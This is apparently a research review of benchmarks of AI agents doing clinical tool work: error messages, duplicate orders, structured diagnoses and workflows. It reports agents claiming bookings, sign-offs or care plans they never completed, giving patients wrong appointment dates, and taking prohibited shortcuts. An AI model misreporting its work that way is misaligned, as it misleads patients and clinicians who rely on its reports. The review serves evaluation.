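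### An error message that the guard hid

The guard did worst on tasks in which agents applied simple rules to these hospital records and then wrote to the chart. On these tasks, the guard cut Qwen3.5's successes from 481 to 297 in the 732 runs with faults, and by nearly half, from 125 to 69, in the 138 runs without faults.

In the logs, all 290 runs that succeeded without the guard and failed with it showed the same pattern. Qwen3.5 sent searches with invalid parameters, and the server returned detailed errors. The guard could not verify any results, so it replaced those errors with a general message that verification had failed. The agent then kept sending invalid searches and never made the required write, probably because it did not receive the detailed errors.

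Unsafe records for Qwen3.5 fell from 12 to 0 on these tasks, but the agent also completed far fewer orders, so the drop alone doesn't show that it became safer.

It is less certain that a detailed message would have rescued those runs. Zhan and colleagues found the pattern afterwards and didn't test a guard that kept the original errors. GPT-OSS improved from 519 to 726 successes with the same guard, so the general message didn't make every model fail. Perhaps GPT-OSS wrote fewer invalid searches to begin with.

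*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares different wordings of the same error message across five models. When the agent's own call contained the error, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, the wording hardly affected how often the agent recovered. Every version's recovery rate was within four points of the rate for a generic notice.

The wording of the message made a large difference when the agent had to do something specific. When the agent lacked permission, a message that named the login tool led to recovery in 53% of trials, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue." Advice can also do harm, since removing an instruction to run a terminal command raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points. A good message for an agent therefore states the cause and names a repair the agent can make with its own tools.

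The message should also make clear what kind of error has occurred, since "Verification failed" could mean either a dropped connection or a refused permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that a dropped connection will probably clear, but an agent can't fix a refused permission and should stop and tell the user.

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* records the decision that errors about invalid parameters should go to the model as the result of its call, so that it can correct the parameters. A guard can return these errors and still withhold unverified data. Dip's team got good results by withholding bad numbers, which doesn't require hiding the reason.

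### Timeouts and duplicate orders

The guard did best on the fault that hospitals might fear most. In 60 runs per configuration, the server stored the order but the reply timed out. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the number of duplicate orders depended on what happened next:

| Response to the timeout | Duplicates in 60 runs |
|---|---|
| Software retries automatically | 51 |
| Agent decides for itself | 5 |
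| Guard compares the lists | 0 |

When the server hadn't stored the order, none of the three produced duplicates. Automatic retry is therefore harmless in that case, but almost always wrong when the server has already stored the order.

With the guard, none of the nine configurations produced a duplicate in these 60 runs, but that doesn't mean they all placed the right order. Llama and Phi also produced no duplicates without the guard, even though they failed most of their tasks.

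In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) found the same problem with automatic retries in simulated business services such as billing and email. When software under the agent retried failed calls without notifying the agent, the share of faulted runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A hospital should turn off automatic retries for any write that isn't safe to repeat, including retries built into standard software libraries.

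However, the guard's procedure fails if a stored order doesn't appear in the next search. Zhan and colleagues tested this by briefly hiding the new order. All four models they tried with the guard failed all 60 of their runs. This was almost inevitable, because when the search doesn't return the new order, the guard's rule treats it as never stored and sends a second one.

Such delays occur in real systems. Google Cloud's *Long-running operations best practices* warns that a search of a FHIR store may not return every patient immediately after an import. A bulk import is much larger than one order, but a hospital would still need to know how quickly its own server shows new entries.

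The guard was also unreliable when someone else was writing to the same chart. When another program added an equivalent order, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with the guard, compared with 3 without it. If a doctor orders potassium while the agent is waiting, the guard may mistake the doctor's order for the agent's.

An empty search after a timeout has three possible explanations. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what follows from each. Applied to the potassium order, their analysis gives these totals:

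| What happened to the original order | Agent doesn't resend | Agent resends as a new request | Agent resends with the original key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server never received it | 0 orders | 1 order | 1 order |
| It is still on its way | 1 order | 2 orders | 1 order |
| The server stored it, but searches don't show it yet | 1 order | 2 orders | 1 order |

Only the last column is right every time. It depends on an idempotency key, which the server has to support.

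### Why checking isn't enough

The models in Zhan's experiment are small, and stronger ones handle an ordinary timeout much better. Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and told them to do everything exactly once. When the server had executed a write and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before resending. But when the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

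Better reasoning can't close that gap. Li proves that no agent relying only on checks can avoid duplicates if a request may be delayed indefinitely. Suppose the server never received the potassium order. To complete the task, the agent must eventually resend it, say within ten minutes. If the original order instead arrives after an hour, the agent sees exactly the same timeout and empty searches for the first ten minutes, so it resends the order in this case too, and the patient ends up with two potassium orders.

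If the longest possible delay is known, the agent can wait until it has passed and then check, but few services state a maximum. With delays of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to the right outcome in 99% of Li's runs. With delays that ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%, and an hour is a long time to hold up an urgent drug.

An unreliable check may be worse than none. When a service offered no way to check whether a write had gone through, the strongest models escalated to a person for help in 87% of the relevant runs and duplicated 13% of the writes. When they could check, they duplicated about 30%, because they relied on a search that couldn't show a delayed request.

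The promise of a check can have the same effect. Li's own guard told GPT-6 Sol that the guard would verify a write before repeating it. With delayed requests, the model then asked for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. MedGuard could also make an agent less careful if the agent learned to rely on it, though Zhan's experiments didn't measure this. The final report probably wouldn't alert anyone either, since Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated something.

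### Idempotency keys and conditional creates

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a light switch to "off" is idempotent, but pressing a button that toggles it isn't. A normal POST request isn't idempotent either, but an idempotency key makes it safe to repeat.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft web standard, describes how a server can recognize a repeated request. The sender attaches a unique key to the request. The server records the key and, if it arrives again, returns the original result without repeating the operation. If the first request is still in progress, the server reports a conflict. If the key arrives with a different payload, the server should reject the request. Under that last rule, if an agent ordered 30 mEq and then rewrote the order as 20 mEq, the server would reject the second order, provided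 both had the same key.

Payment companies such as Stripe have used keys like this for years. Li tested a version of the simulation in which every service accepted them. Agents attached keys in 98% of the faulted runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Resending a delayed write with its original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry.

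In *UndoBench* (2026), another test outside medicine, servers filtered out repeated requests in all 12 workflows. Two commercial models completed 960 runs with no duplicates.

Agents can still choose the wrong key. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 trials when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no mistakes. A harness that generates and attaches the key itself avoids the problem.

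Some health software already accepts idempotency keys. Health Gorilla's *Idempotent Requests* describes a header that carries the key in POST requests to the company's data service. If the key and payload match an earlier request, the service returns the original response.

FHIR's own remedy is the conditional create. For a potassium order whose payload contains a unique identifier, the harness would add a line like this to the request:

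`If-None-Exist: identifier=http://hospital.example/agent-orders|7f3a`

After a timeout, the harness resends the payload with the same line. If the original was only delayed, the server creates the order from the copy and ignores the original when it arrives, because both have the same line. A search by patient and drug without an identifier could match last week's order and block today's.

The method works only if the server's search is up to date and the server searches and creates in one step. Wang (2021), in *hapi fhir protect against race conditions*, reported duplicates on HAPI FHIR, the server software that MedAgentBench also uses, even though every request included `If-None-Exist`. Wang's team had sent several requests at once and suspected that the server had run all the searches before storing anything. They avoided the problem by sending one request at a time. A harness can also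 send its own retries one at a time, but it can't control a request already on its way.

Oracle's *Conditional Create* documents the feature for one vendor's software, but other servers may lack it. HL7 requires every FHIR server to publish a description of what it can do, so a harness can check for the feature before it places any orders.

Zhan and colleagues tested neither idempotency keys nor conditional creates. The experiments that support keys took place outside medicine, mostly in simulated services. A clinical test could easily repeat the 60 tasks with the hidden order, adding an identifier to each request. If the fault hid the order only from the guard's search, the server would still find the stored order and ignore the copy.

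If a hospital's server supports neither remedy, the harness should treat an empty search result after a timeout as "unknown". It can then hold the order and prompt a pharmacist to check the chart before anyone resends it.

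## Diagnoses returned as structured data: MIRA, MedCTA and CliniCARE-Bench

A record system can refuse an order that has no patient, but it will accept almost any diagnosis. Suppose an agent closes a case with this tool call:

`{"tool": "Admission", "parameters": {"diagnosis": "Left sided pneumonia"}}`

The call that returns the diagnosis parses, fits its schema and names a real disease. But a doctor who receives it can't tell whether the agent read a chest X-ray, asked for one that nobody had taken, or guessed from the patient's cough. Software can check even less, because the diagnosis is free text with no diagnostic code.

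### MIRA: coded requests and a free-text diagnosis

MIRA, the emergency-department agent that Ferber and colleagues built, records its diagnoses in this form. They tested it on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and started with only the patient's main symptom. It then questioned a second language model, which played the patient and answered from the real patient's documented history.

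MIRA's requests are tightly constrained. For a blood test, it must choose one of 246 LOINC codes, and token masking prevents it from writing any other. For a scan, Ferber and colleagues give it 16 types of imaging and 19 body regions to choose from. The catalogue of 85,257 procedures is too long to list, so MIRA searches it in plain words and receives up to ten options. Drug names are free text, but the route of administration must be one of 33 values.

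When MIRA requests tests for potassium and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, the harness sends the request to a FHIR server in the sandbox. Software there finds the patient's earliest results from the first 24 hours in hospital and returns them as FHIR observations. MIRA might then receive "Potassium: 4.2 mEq/L (3.5 - 5.4)" and "D-Dimer: N/A", where N/A means the real patient never had the test. For a scan, it gets the radiologist's written report, with any mention of the diagnosis blanked out.

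The case ends when MIRA calls the Admission tool, whose only parameter is a short diagnosis. If it hasn't called the tool after 20 turns, the harness forces it to. MIRA could write that the cause is unclear, but the schema has no separate value for that.

Several ICD codes can be right for one patient, so the team couldn't score the diagnoses by matching codes. A language model compared MIRA's text with the discharge diagnosis instead. A physician who checked 200 of these comparisons agreed with 96.5% of them. Some disagreements were about detail, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" counts as pneumonia. Either answer might be enough to admit the patient, but software that starts a pneumonia protocol would need the agent's output to specify which one.

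MIRA's diagnosis was right in 88.9% of cases. It missed 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis but more than a quarter of the pneumonias. On a subset of 311 cases, it scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four fully qualified specialists and 71.1% for six other doctors, four of them still in training.

The doctors had the same tools as MIRA, but the comparison was not entirely fair. Doctors usually order blood tests in panels, and the team left panels out to make the task harder for the agent. The doctors therefore had to tick each test separately, while a language model can easily list 30. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests the real patients had received, and the specialists requested 28%. The extra results probably helped MIRA, so part of its lead may come from the ordering screen. One of the paper's reviewers similarly objected that the task suited an AI agent better than a human.

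### Errors in MIRA's orders

A physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients. The written dosing instruction was wrong in only one prescription, but the structured fields had 15 wrong routes, 11 wrong doses and 8 wrong units. A nurse who read the text would have got the right instruction more often than software that read the fields.

One patient's medication list, which Ferber and colleagues print with the drug names removed, shows how the two can disagree:

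| Written instruction | What the structured fields contain |
|---|---|
| 6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime | 6 mg, once a day |
| 5 mg as needed for constipation | 5 mg, once a day |
| 1 drop in both eyes four times daily | No dose, four times a day |

In the first row, the fields omit 8 mg of the daily dose. In the second, they record an as-needed drug as a daily one, because MIRA's tool has no field for "as needed". FHIR has such a field and also allows several dosage instructions in one order, so the limitation is in the tool. Both rows would pass a schema check, and only comparing the text with the fields would reveal the discrepancies.

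MIRA also ordered ondansetron twice for one patient. For another, it correctly started two blood thinners together but left out when to stop one of them. Duplicates made up 4.6% of MIRA's medication entries, compared with 6.8% for the specialists and 0.7% for the other doctors, so duplication isn't unique to agents.

In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, MIRA had to decide whether to admit patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lung. It admitted all 38 who needed a bed, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they take up beds that a full hospital needs for other patients.

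### Cases chosen because they had an answer

The team kept only patients whose main discharge diagnosis agreed with the emergency department's. Two physicians then reviewed 600 of these cases and excluded 26 because crucial information was missing, such as a chest image for a patient with pneumonia.

Reviewers of the paper by Ferber and colleagues objected that this selection removed the ambiguity of real emergency medicine. They also questioned using the discharge diagnosis as the correct answer, since it may rest on results that arrived after the patient had left the emergency department. The team replied that requiring the two diagnoses to agree ensured there was enough evidence early on. The team also had a physician examine 90 cases using only the data from the patient's first presentation, and the physician agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90.

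This reply largely answers the objection about the discharge diagnosis, although the check is weaker if the physician already knew the recorded answer. But it strengthens the objection about selection. If a physician can diagnose all 90 cases from the early data, the test contains few cases where the right response is "we can't tell yet". Real patients with missing X-rays still need a doctor, and MIRA's score is little evidence of how it would handle them.

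In the simulation, the agent can also infer from any result other than N/A that the original doctors thought the test worth ordering, a hint it wouldn't get in a real emergency department. The doctors in the study had the same hint, so it doesn't explain MIRA's lead, but it may have raised everyone's scores.

Another reviewer worried that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a tidy summary that a doctor wrote afterwards. Ferber's team checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early. That rules out the most obvious kind of leak, but the simulated patient may still be clearer than real patients, who ramble, forget and contradict themselves.

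### MedCTA: 18 models and no complete trajectory

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for agents that had to work with medical images. It tested 18 models on 107 tasks based on scans, pathology slides and scanned documents. In a typical task, the agent is given a CT image and must identify the type of clot in the veins. It has five tools but isn't told which to use or in what order.

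For each task, the team prepared a reference trajectory, which lists the tool, its parameters and the result at each step. A language model drafted these trajectories, and technical annotators and clinicians corrected them. In the clot example, the draft included a step in which the agent drew a box around the veins before looking for a blockage. The annotators removed that step because it added a point of failure without improving the diagnosis.

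The best model scored 31.54% for its final answers when it used the tools, and the best open model scored 27.80%. These scores equal 33.75 and 29.75 tasks out of 107, so an answer could evidently earn partial credit. All 18 models scored zero under the strict criteria for a whole trajectory, so even the right answers seem to have come from runs that contained an error or departed from the reference. The zeros also suggest that the criteria are very demanding, and they don't help in choosing between the models.

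Most failures had little to do with medicine. Ashraf and colleagues attribute them mainly to breaches of the tool-calling protocol, stopping too early and choosing the wrong tool. A harness can detect a breach of protocol, but it can't easily detect that an agent has stopped too early, because the final answer is well formed and nothing in it shows that a measurement is missing.

To separate these errors from medical ones, the team told the models which tool to use at each step but left them to fill in the parameters and write the answer. Accuracy rose by up to 35%, which suggests that much of the problem was in managing the tools. The experiment can't show whether the remaining errors came from wrong parameters, such as the wrong region of an image, or from misreading what the tool returned.

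The tasks explain MIRA's much higher score better than the models do, since MIRA used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and MedCTA included frontier models. MIRA read a radiologist's report on each scan, so a specialist had already done the part that MedCTA's agents found hard. It also had to recognise only eight conditions, and masking ruled out many of the invalid parameters that MedCTA counts against a model. Ferber's team scored the diagnosis regardless of the steps that led to it. MIRA requested only half of the recorded blood tests, so it would probably have done badly too if it had needed to reproduce the original doctors' steps.

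### CliniCARE-Bench: right verdicts, prohibited shortcuts

CliniCARE-Bench, from Scale AI, scores both the agent's answer and its investigation. It includes many cases that can't be settled from the record, which MIRA's test mostly left out. Agents audit past hospital stays by answering 25 clinician-written questions, each applied to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV. They return one of four verdicts, with a stated confidence and references to the evidence.

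One question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The test is creatinine, and a rise of 0.3 mg/dL or of half the baseline counts as an injury. For a patient with a baseline of 1.0 mg/dL, the verdicts work like this:

| Record for the 48 hours after the scan | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Creatinine of 1.1, then 1.4 | Yes |
| Creatinine of 1.1, then 1.2 | No |
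| One creatinine, of 1.1 | Indeterminate: lack of data |
| Creatinine of 1.1, then 1.4, in a patient on long-term dialysis | Indeterminate: medically ambiguous |

A single normal value isn't enough to answer "No", because the peak may have come later. The dialysis patient's values are all available, but they no longer show how well the patient's own kidneys work.

The clinicians also listed prohibited shortcuts for each question. An agent may not, for example, infer an event from a billing code alone, or treat the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. A language model, GPT-5.5, compared each agent's report and log with this list. The table shows five of the 16 systems:

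| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict without a prohibited shortcut | Yes or No given when the record couldn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |

About one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the clinicians had prohibited. Gemini was also the most likely of the 16 models to answer that a question couldn't be settled, so an agent that is cautious in its conclusions can still investigate carelessly.

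Scale AI describes a patient with liver failure who arrived confused. The question was whether the record established what had triggered the confusion and whether the doctors had checked the likely triggers. The patient had stopped taking the drug that clears the toxins behind such confusion, which is a plausible trigger. Settling on that explanation would have been a shortcut, because the patient also had fluid in the abdomen and nobody had sampled it for infection, the most dangerous possibility. The right verdict was therefore "lack of data".

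Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them answered that the fluid wasn't infected, based on tests of other parts of the body. GPT-5.6 Sol's response noted that the fluid test was missing but still answered "No". The three systems that chose the right verdict documented none of the required checks, so a doctor couldn't have told their answers from lucky guesses.

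The agents didn't pursue a question, and no validator would have caught this error because every value in the reports could be accurate.

The reference verdicts may also contain errors. Three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, voted on each case, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases where all three disagreed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of 24 split ones. If that rate held for all 183 split cases, clinicians would reject about 46 of the 750 reference verdicts. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports and didn't search the record themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three models missed.

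GPT-5.5 thus helped set the answers and graded the shortcuts, and it also ranked first. Its half-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is not evidence that it performs better. The finding that shortcuts are common is more reliable, since every system, including GPT-5.5, lost at least 4.8 points.

Running an agent again would not expose many of these errors. When Scale AI repeated cases three times, the systems often returned the same wrong verdict each time.

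### Fields that a diagnosis needs

A better output for the patient with liver failure might look like this:

```
{
  "diagnosis": { "text": "Hepatic encephalopathy", "code": "K76.82" },
  "question": "Does the record establish the trigger?",
  "verdict": "lack_of_data",
  "evidence": [
    { "claim": "Stopped medication before admission",
      "record": "DocumentReference/310" }
  ],
  "missing": [
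    { "item": "Test of abdominal fluid", "reason": "never_done" }
  ],
  "failed_calls": [
    { "tool": "search_imaging", "error": "timeout" }
  ]
}
```

The doctor can now see that the confusion has a diagnosis but no established cause, and can see which test would help. Software can hold back any action that depends on the cause.

The references are the best-tested part of the structured output. In CliniCARE-Bench, at least 98.5% of the record identifiers that agents cited matched something they had retrieved in the same run. A harness can look up each identifier and reject any that don't match. But a real record may not support the claim attached to it, just as a real code may name the wrong drug. The cited evidence supported between 87% and 97% of claims, and this share depended more on the harness than on the model. That is encouraging for hospitals, because they can change the harness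 themselves. Most unsupported claims went beyond the evidence, and far fewer contradicted it.

References also can't show what an agent left out. The reports covered only 60% to 84% of the findings that the clinicians considered necessary. The `missing` field should therefore start from a checklist that clinicians write in advance for each clinical question, and the agent should have to account for every item. Scale AI's questions have lists of 4 to 11 such findings, but Scale AI used the lists for grading and didn't show them to the agents.

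Systems often fail to use an "insufficient evidence" value when they should. All 16 systems had two such values available, but still gave a firm verdict in 21% to 55% of the cases that called for one of them. When they chose "lack of data", they were right only 46% to 67% of the time. Usman's open-weight models also mostly ignored an "unknown" value. The harness can help by rejecting a "Yes" or "No" while a required item is missing. It should keep the two indeterminate values separate, because a lack of data may call for another test, while an ambiguous case needs a specialist.

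The example has no confidence field. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, which is close enough to be useful. For the three Gemini models, the difference was about 25 points, and the models used only a few distinct confidence values. The meaning of the number can also be unclear. In the liver case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the correct verdict, "lack of data", with 0% confidence. The 0% may have meant no confidence in any particular trigger, but a program that discards low-confidence verdicts would have discarded one of the three correct ones. A hospital should define the field precisely and test it on the model it uses before showing it to doctors.

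The field for failed tool calls resembles the record that Demirhan's team proposed to store with each answer, but it seems to be untested in diagnosis. The harness should fill in this field and use it to check the others. If the search for laboratory results had timed out, for example, `never_done` would be a guess, because someone might have tested the fluid.

MIRA's "N/A" doesn't show why a result is missing, and a doctor's next step depends on the reason. A broken machine may call for another laboratory, a test that nobody ordered may call for a new order, and a failed search may call for another search. Ferber and colleagues defend the "N/A" as realistic, but their comparison, a laboratory machine that is out of order, covers only the first case.

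## Work reported as done but not done: three workflow benchmarks

An agent can also report an action it never took. It may write "refer to cardiology" in a patient's plan without creating the referral, and a doctor who reads the plan will probably assume the cardiologist has received it. The record system can't reject an order that nobody sent, so no error appears. Three benchmarks from 2026 compare what agents write with what the software stored or logged. In all three, most failures had little to do with malformed calls.

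### A referral in the plan but not in the record

The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for written advice. They cover 21 specialties and take 27 tool calls on average. Nine of the agent's 14 tools search the record, four create entries such as drug orders and referrals, and one writes files.

The tasks have 670 checkpoints in all, several per task. To check an action, grading software searches the server for entries that the agent created during the run. If the agent should have prescribed a statin, the software looks for an order with the right drug, dose range and frequency. A sentence about statins in the note doesn't count. Language models help grade the reasoning and the notes. GPT-5.5 had the best result at 46%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%.

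| Type of failed checkpoint | Average share, 12 models | Share for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Action | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% |

The researchers looked more closely at the top two models' failures. Most of the failed actions were what they call output gaps, in which the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the matching entry. A validator can't catch these because there is no call to validate.

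The paper's main example is the patient with failing adrenal glands, a 69-year-old woman with fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast pulse. She has the secondary form of the disease, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. Claude Opus 4.6 found a note with this diagnosis and called it "very informative". It then concluded from a high level of renin, a kidney enzyme, that she had the primary form, in which the adrenal glands themselves are diseased. It recommended fludrocortisone, which she doesn't need and which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. According to the paper, the agent also included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never created the order.

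The example is less clear than it sounds, because the plan printed in the paper is to refer her only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. An immediate order would have contradicted that plan. The printed request is also for a plan that includes referrals, saved to a file, with no explicit instruction to place them. Some output gaps may therefore reflect a different reading of the request. Even so, if a conditional referral exists only in a text file, somebody has to remember it six weeks later.

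Making an agent's orders match its plan also produces wrong orders when the plan is wrong. An agent that followed this plan exactly would have prescribed fludrocortisone. MedGuard had a similar effect on weak agents, which wrote more wrong entries after it repaired their searches.

### Workflows that stop before the last step

CHI-Bench, from Chen and colleagues, has 75 mostly administrative tasks, divided equally among three kinds of work. In prior authorization, a clinic requests the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. In utilization management, the insurer's nurses and doctors review such requests. In care management, a nurse phones a high-risk patient, asks for consent to join a support programme and writes a care plan. The agents have 87 tools across 20 simulated apps, and a handbook of 1,290 documents.

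A run passes only if software finds the right outcome in the saved record and a language-model judge approves the reasoning. The judge was a Claude model, as was the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6. When GLM-5.2 judged the same runs, Opus 4.6's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, barely above GPT-5.5's 20.9%. The tasks are feasible, since a healthcare worker who tried 15 of them completed 13.

The team sorted all 5,886 failed runs by main cause:

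| Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or protocol judgement | 35.4% |
| Required final action never invoked | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, looped or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Misread policy | 13.2% |
| Tool-use error | 10.7% |
| Fault in the test software | 1.0% |
| Fabrication | 0.8% |

In one run, Grok 4.3 had to request approval for shoulder surgery. It collected the evidence but saved the request form without any answers. The tool returned `ready_to_submit=false` and listed 16 missing fields. The agent already had the information to fill them in, but it stopped and recommended next steps. A reader of its report could at least see that the work was unfinished.

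In a worse case, involving a cataract, Grok 4.3 acted for the insurer and described a nurse's review and a doctor's sign-off without making any tool calls.

The 0.8% for fabrication evidently leaves out cases like this one. The team's breakdown shows no fabrications in utilization management, where the cataract case belongs, probably because the team's sorting software could label a run as unfinished before any model checked it for fabrication. The 23.3% may therefore include both honest reports of unfinished work and false reports of finished work, and a hospital would want to know how many there are of each.

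Agents left more work unfinished when they had a queue of cases. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all 25 cases of one kind in a single session, and the average pass rate fell to 3.8%. In the prior authorization sessions, neither agent submitted any requests, although they had started most of the cases. In the sessions the team inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. This is another reason to start a fresh run for each patient.

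### Is it safer to stop at the first malformed call?

The tool-use errors came mainly from one harness, DeepAgents, in which a single malformed call can end the run. The same five models ran in another harness, Hermes, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Tasks passed in Hermes | Tasks passed in DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.6% | 3.1% |
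| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The harnesses differ in other ways too, so fatal errors explain only part of the gap.

A hospital might accept a lower pass rate from an agent that stops after an error, because stopping can be safer than continuing. A rejected call changes nothing in the record, and a crash is visible. In one care management run, the server rejected most of Grok 4.3's writes because the dates were in the wrong format. The agent kept retrying, then gave up and wrote a summary of a completed workflow, with consent, assessments and a finished care plan that the server had never accepted. A nurse who receives this summary instead of a crash report may close the case without knowing that anything went wrong.

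However, a crash doesn't undo the steps before it. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had already submitted a request for genetic cancer testing when DeepAgents crashed, though the agent didn't cause the crash in this case. Someone who saw only the crash might submit the request again. Validation was also limited in this run, since the software accepted all the required forms as complete even though the letter to the insurer contained the fragment "has been480.00000000000006".

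Stopping at once also discards work over errors that an agent could easily correct. *PhysicianBench* handles this better by returning a malformed call to the model with an error message and ending the run only if the same tool returns the same error five times in a row. Agents don't always recover even with an error message. In one CHI-Bench run, Kimi K2.6 left the prefix off a tool's name and never corrected it, although the error message listed the right names.

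A hospital could combine a retry limit with a report written by the harness instead of the model. When the limit is reached, the harness would list the entries the server has stored and the steps that remain, so the model cannot describe the run as a success. Only calls that the server has rejected should be retried, since a retry after a timeout can duplicate an order.

### July 2 and July 3

An agent that talks to patients has more opportunities to misreport its work, because the patient can't see the tool calls. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested such agents at Amazon in *PatientAgentBench*. A language model played a patient who wanted, for example, a refill or an appointment. The agent had 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, telehealth and profile changes. Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios.

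Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read each conversation together with the log of tool calls. They scored six qualities from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 4.25, and GPT-5.5 was next at 4.22. Both models were judging themselves, so the order at the top is weak evidence of which model did better. Licensed clinicians also scored a sample of 75 conversations, and their scores were within one point of the judges' in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality.

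Pass rates for workflow accuracy ranged from 58% to 98%. Qwen3-Next-80B scored lowest. It frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had called no tool, so a patient could wait days for a drug that nobody had requested. Qwen3-235B made similar claims. GPT-OSS-120B scored only slightly higher overall than Qwen3-235B, but it rarely invented actions and offered workarounds instead, so general ability isn't the only factor in how often a model makes these false claims.

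The frontier agents called their tools but didn't always report the results correctly. Some agents built on Claude models repeatedly told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had returned July 3. Those patients would arrive a day early, and patients given too late a date would miss their appointment.

The judges seem to have scored wrong dates leniently. Under the written criteria, a confirmation that contradicts the tool's result scores 2, a fail. But Vatanparvar and colleagues report that the wrong date only kept many otherwise good conversations from getting the top score, so some conversations that passed may have left the patient with the wrong date.

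The booking tool causes a related error. If it finds no exact match, it broadens its search and can book the closest slot. Some agents then confirm the booking without comparing the slot with what the patient wanted. The sandbox already gives every free slot an identifier, so the tool could require one and book only that slot.

Models also fail to use tool results outside medicine. Soni measured how often a model called the right tool but did not use the value it returned. Across 17 models, the median rate was 0.68% for cybersecurity questions and 12.24% for finance questions, where a model may already be able to produce a plausible share price without the tool. A model might similarly use a date from earlier in a conversation instead of the tool's date, although nobody has tested whether that caused the July error.

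### Format, omission and judgement

In CHI-Bench, nearly half of the failures were wrong judgements and misread policies, and almost a quarter were missing final actions. About a tenth were tool-use errors, including well-formed calls that used the wrong tool or record.

These shares are approximate because each failed run is counted under only one main cause. The run with the rejected dates counts as a fabrication, although it began with a format error. DeepAgents, however, inflated the number of tool-use errors by making them fatal.

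The 35.4% figure for failures of judgement is also debatable. Half of these failures come from care management, where 15 of the 25 simulated patients begin by refusing to join. A run with one of these patients passes only if the patient freely agrees in the end. Yet the handbook's protocol requires agents to accept the first clear refusal, and the team faults one agent for not doing so. An agent that followed the protocol with these patients would fail the test, so some of the failures attributed to poor judgement may reflect good judgement.

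*PhysicianBench* has no separate category for malformed calls, but omitted orders dominate its action failures. It concludes that action failures are largely independent of a model's ability, because they make up between 14% and 21% of every model's failures. That doesn't follow, because a model with fewer total failures can have a similar share and still fail fewer actions. With invented totals, a model that fails 400 checkpoints and has the average share would fail about 75 actions, while one that fails 200 and has GPT-5.5's share would fail about 39. In the actual results, GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every subcategory, including omitted orders. Stronger models do omit fewer orders, but omissions don't decline much faster than other errors.

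The kind of misreporting changes more. In the patient conversations, the frontier agents invented no tool calls. Their remaining errors were wrong details and actions taken without the patient's agreement. These are harder to detect because a check that a booking exists will pass even if the patient has the wrong date.

Better clinical instructions don't solve this. Vatanparvar's team redesigned two of the agents to ask more clinical questions before acting. Their triage scores rose by an average of 0.59 points and their safety scores by 0.30, but workflow accuracy stayed the same for one agent and fell by 0.09 for the other. All three benchmarks used models available by July 2026. Newer models may misreport less, but a hospital can check reports with ordinary software whichever model it uses.

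### Building the report from the log

The simplest fix for the July error is to stop the model from typing the date. Suppose the booking tool returns this:

```
{
  "status": "booked",
  "appointment_id": "A-417",
  "date": "2026-07-03",
  "time": "09:30"
}
```

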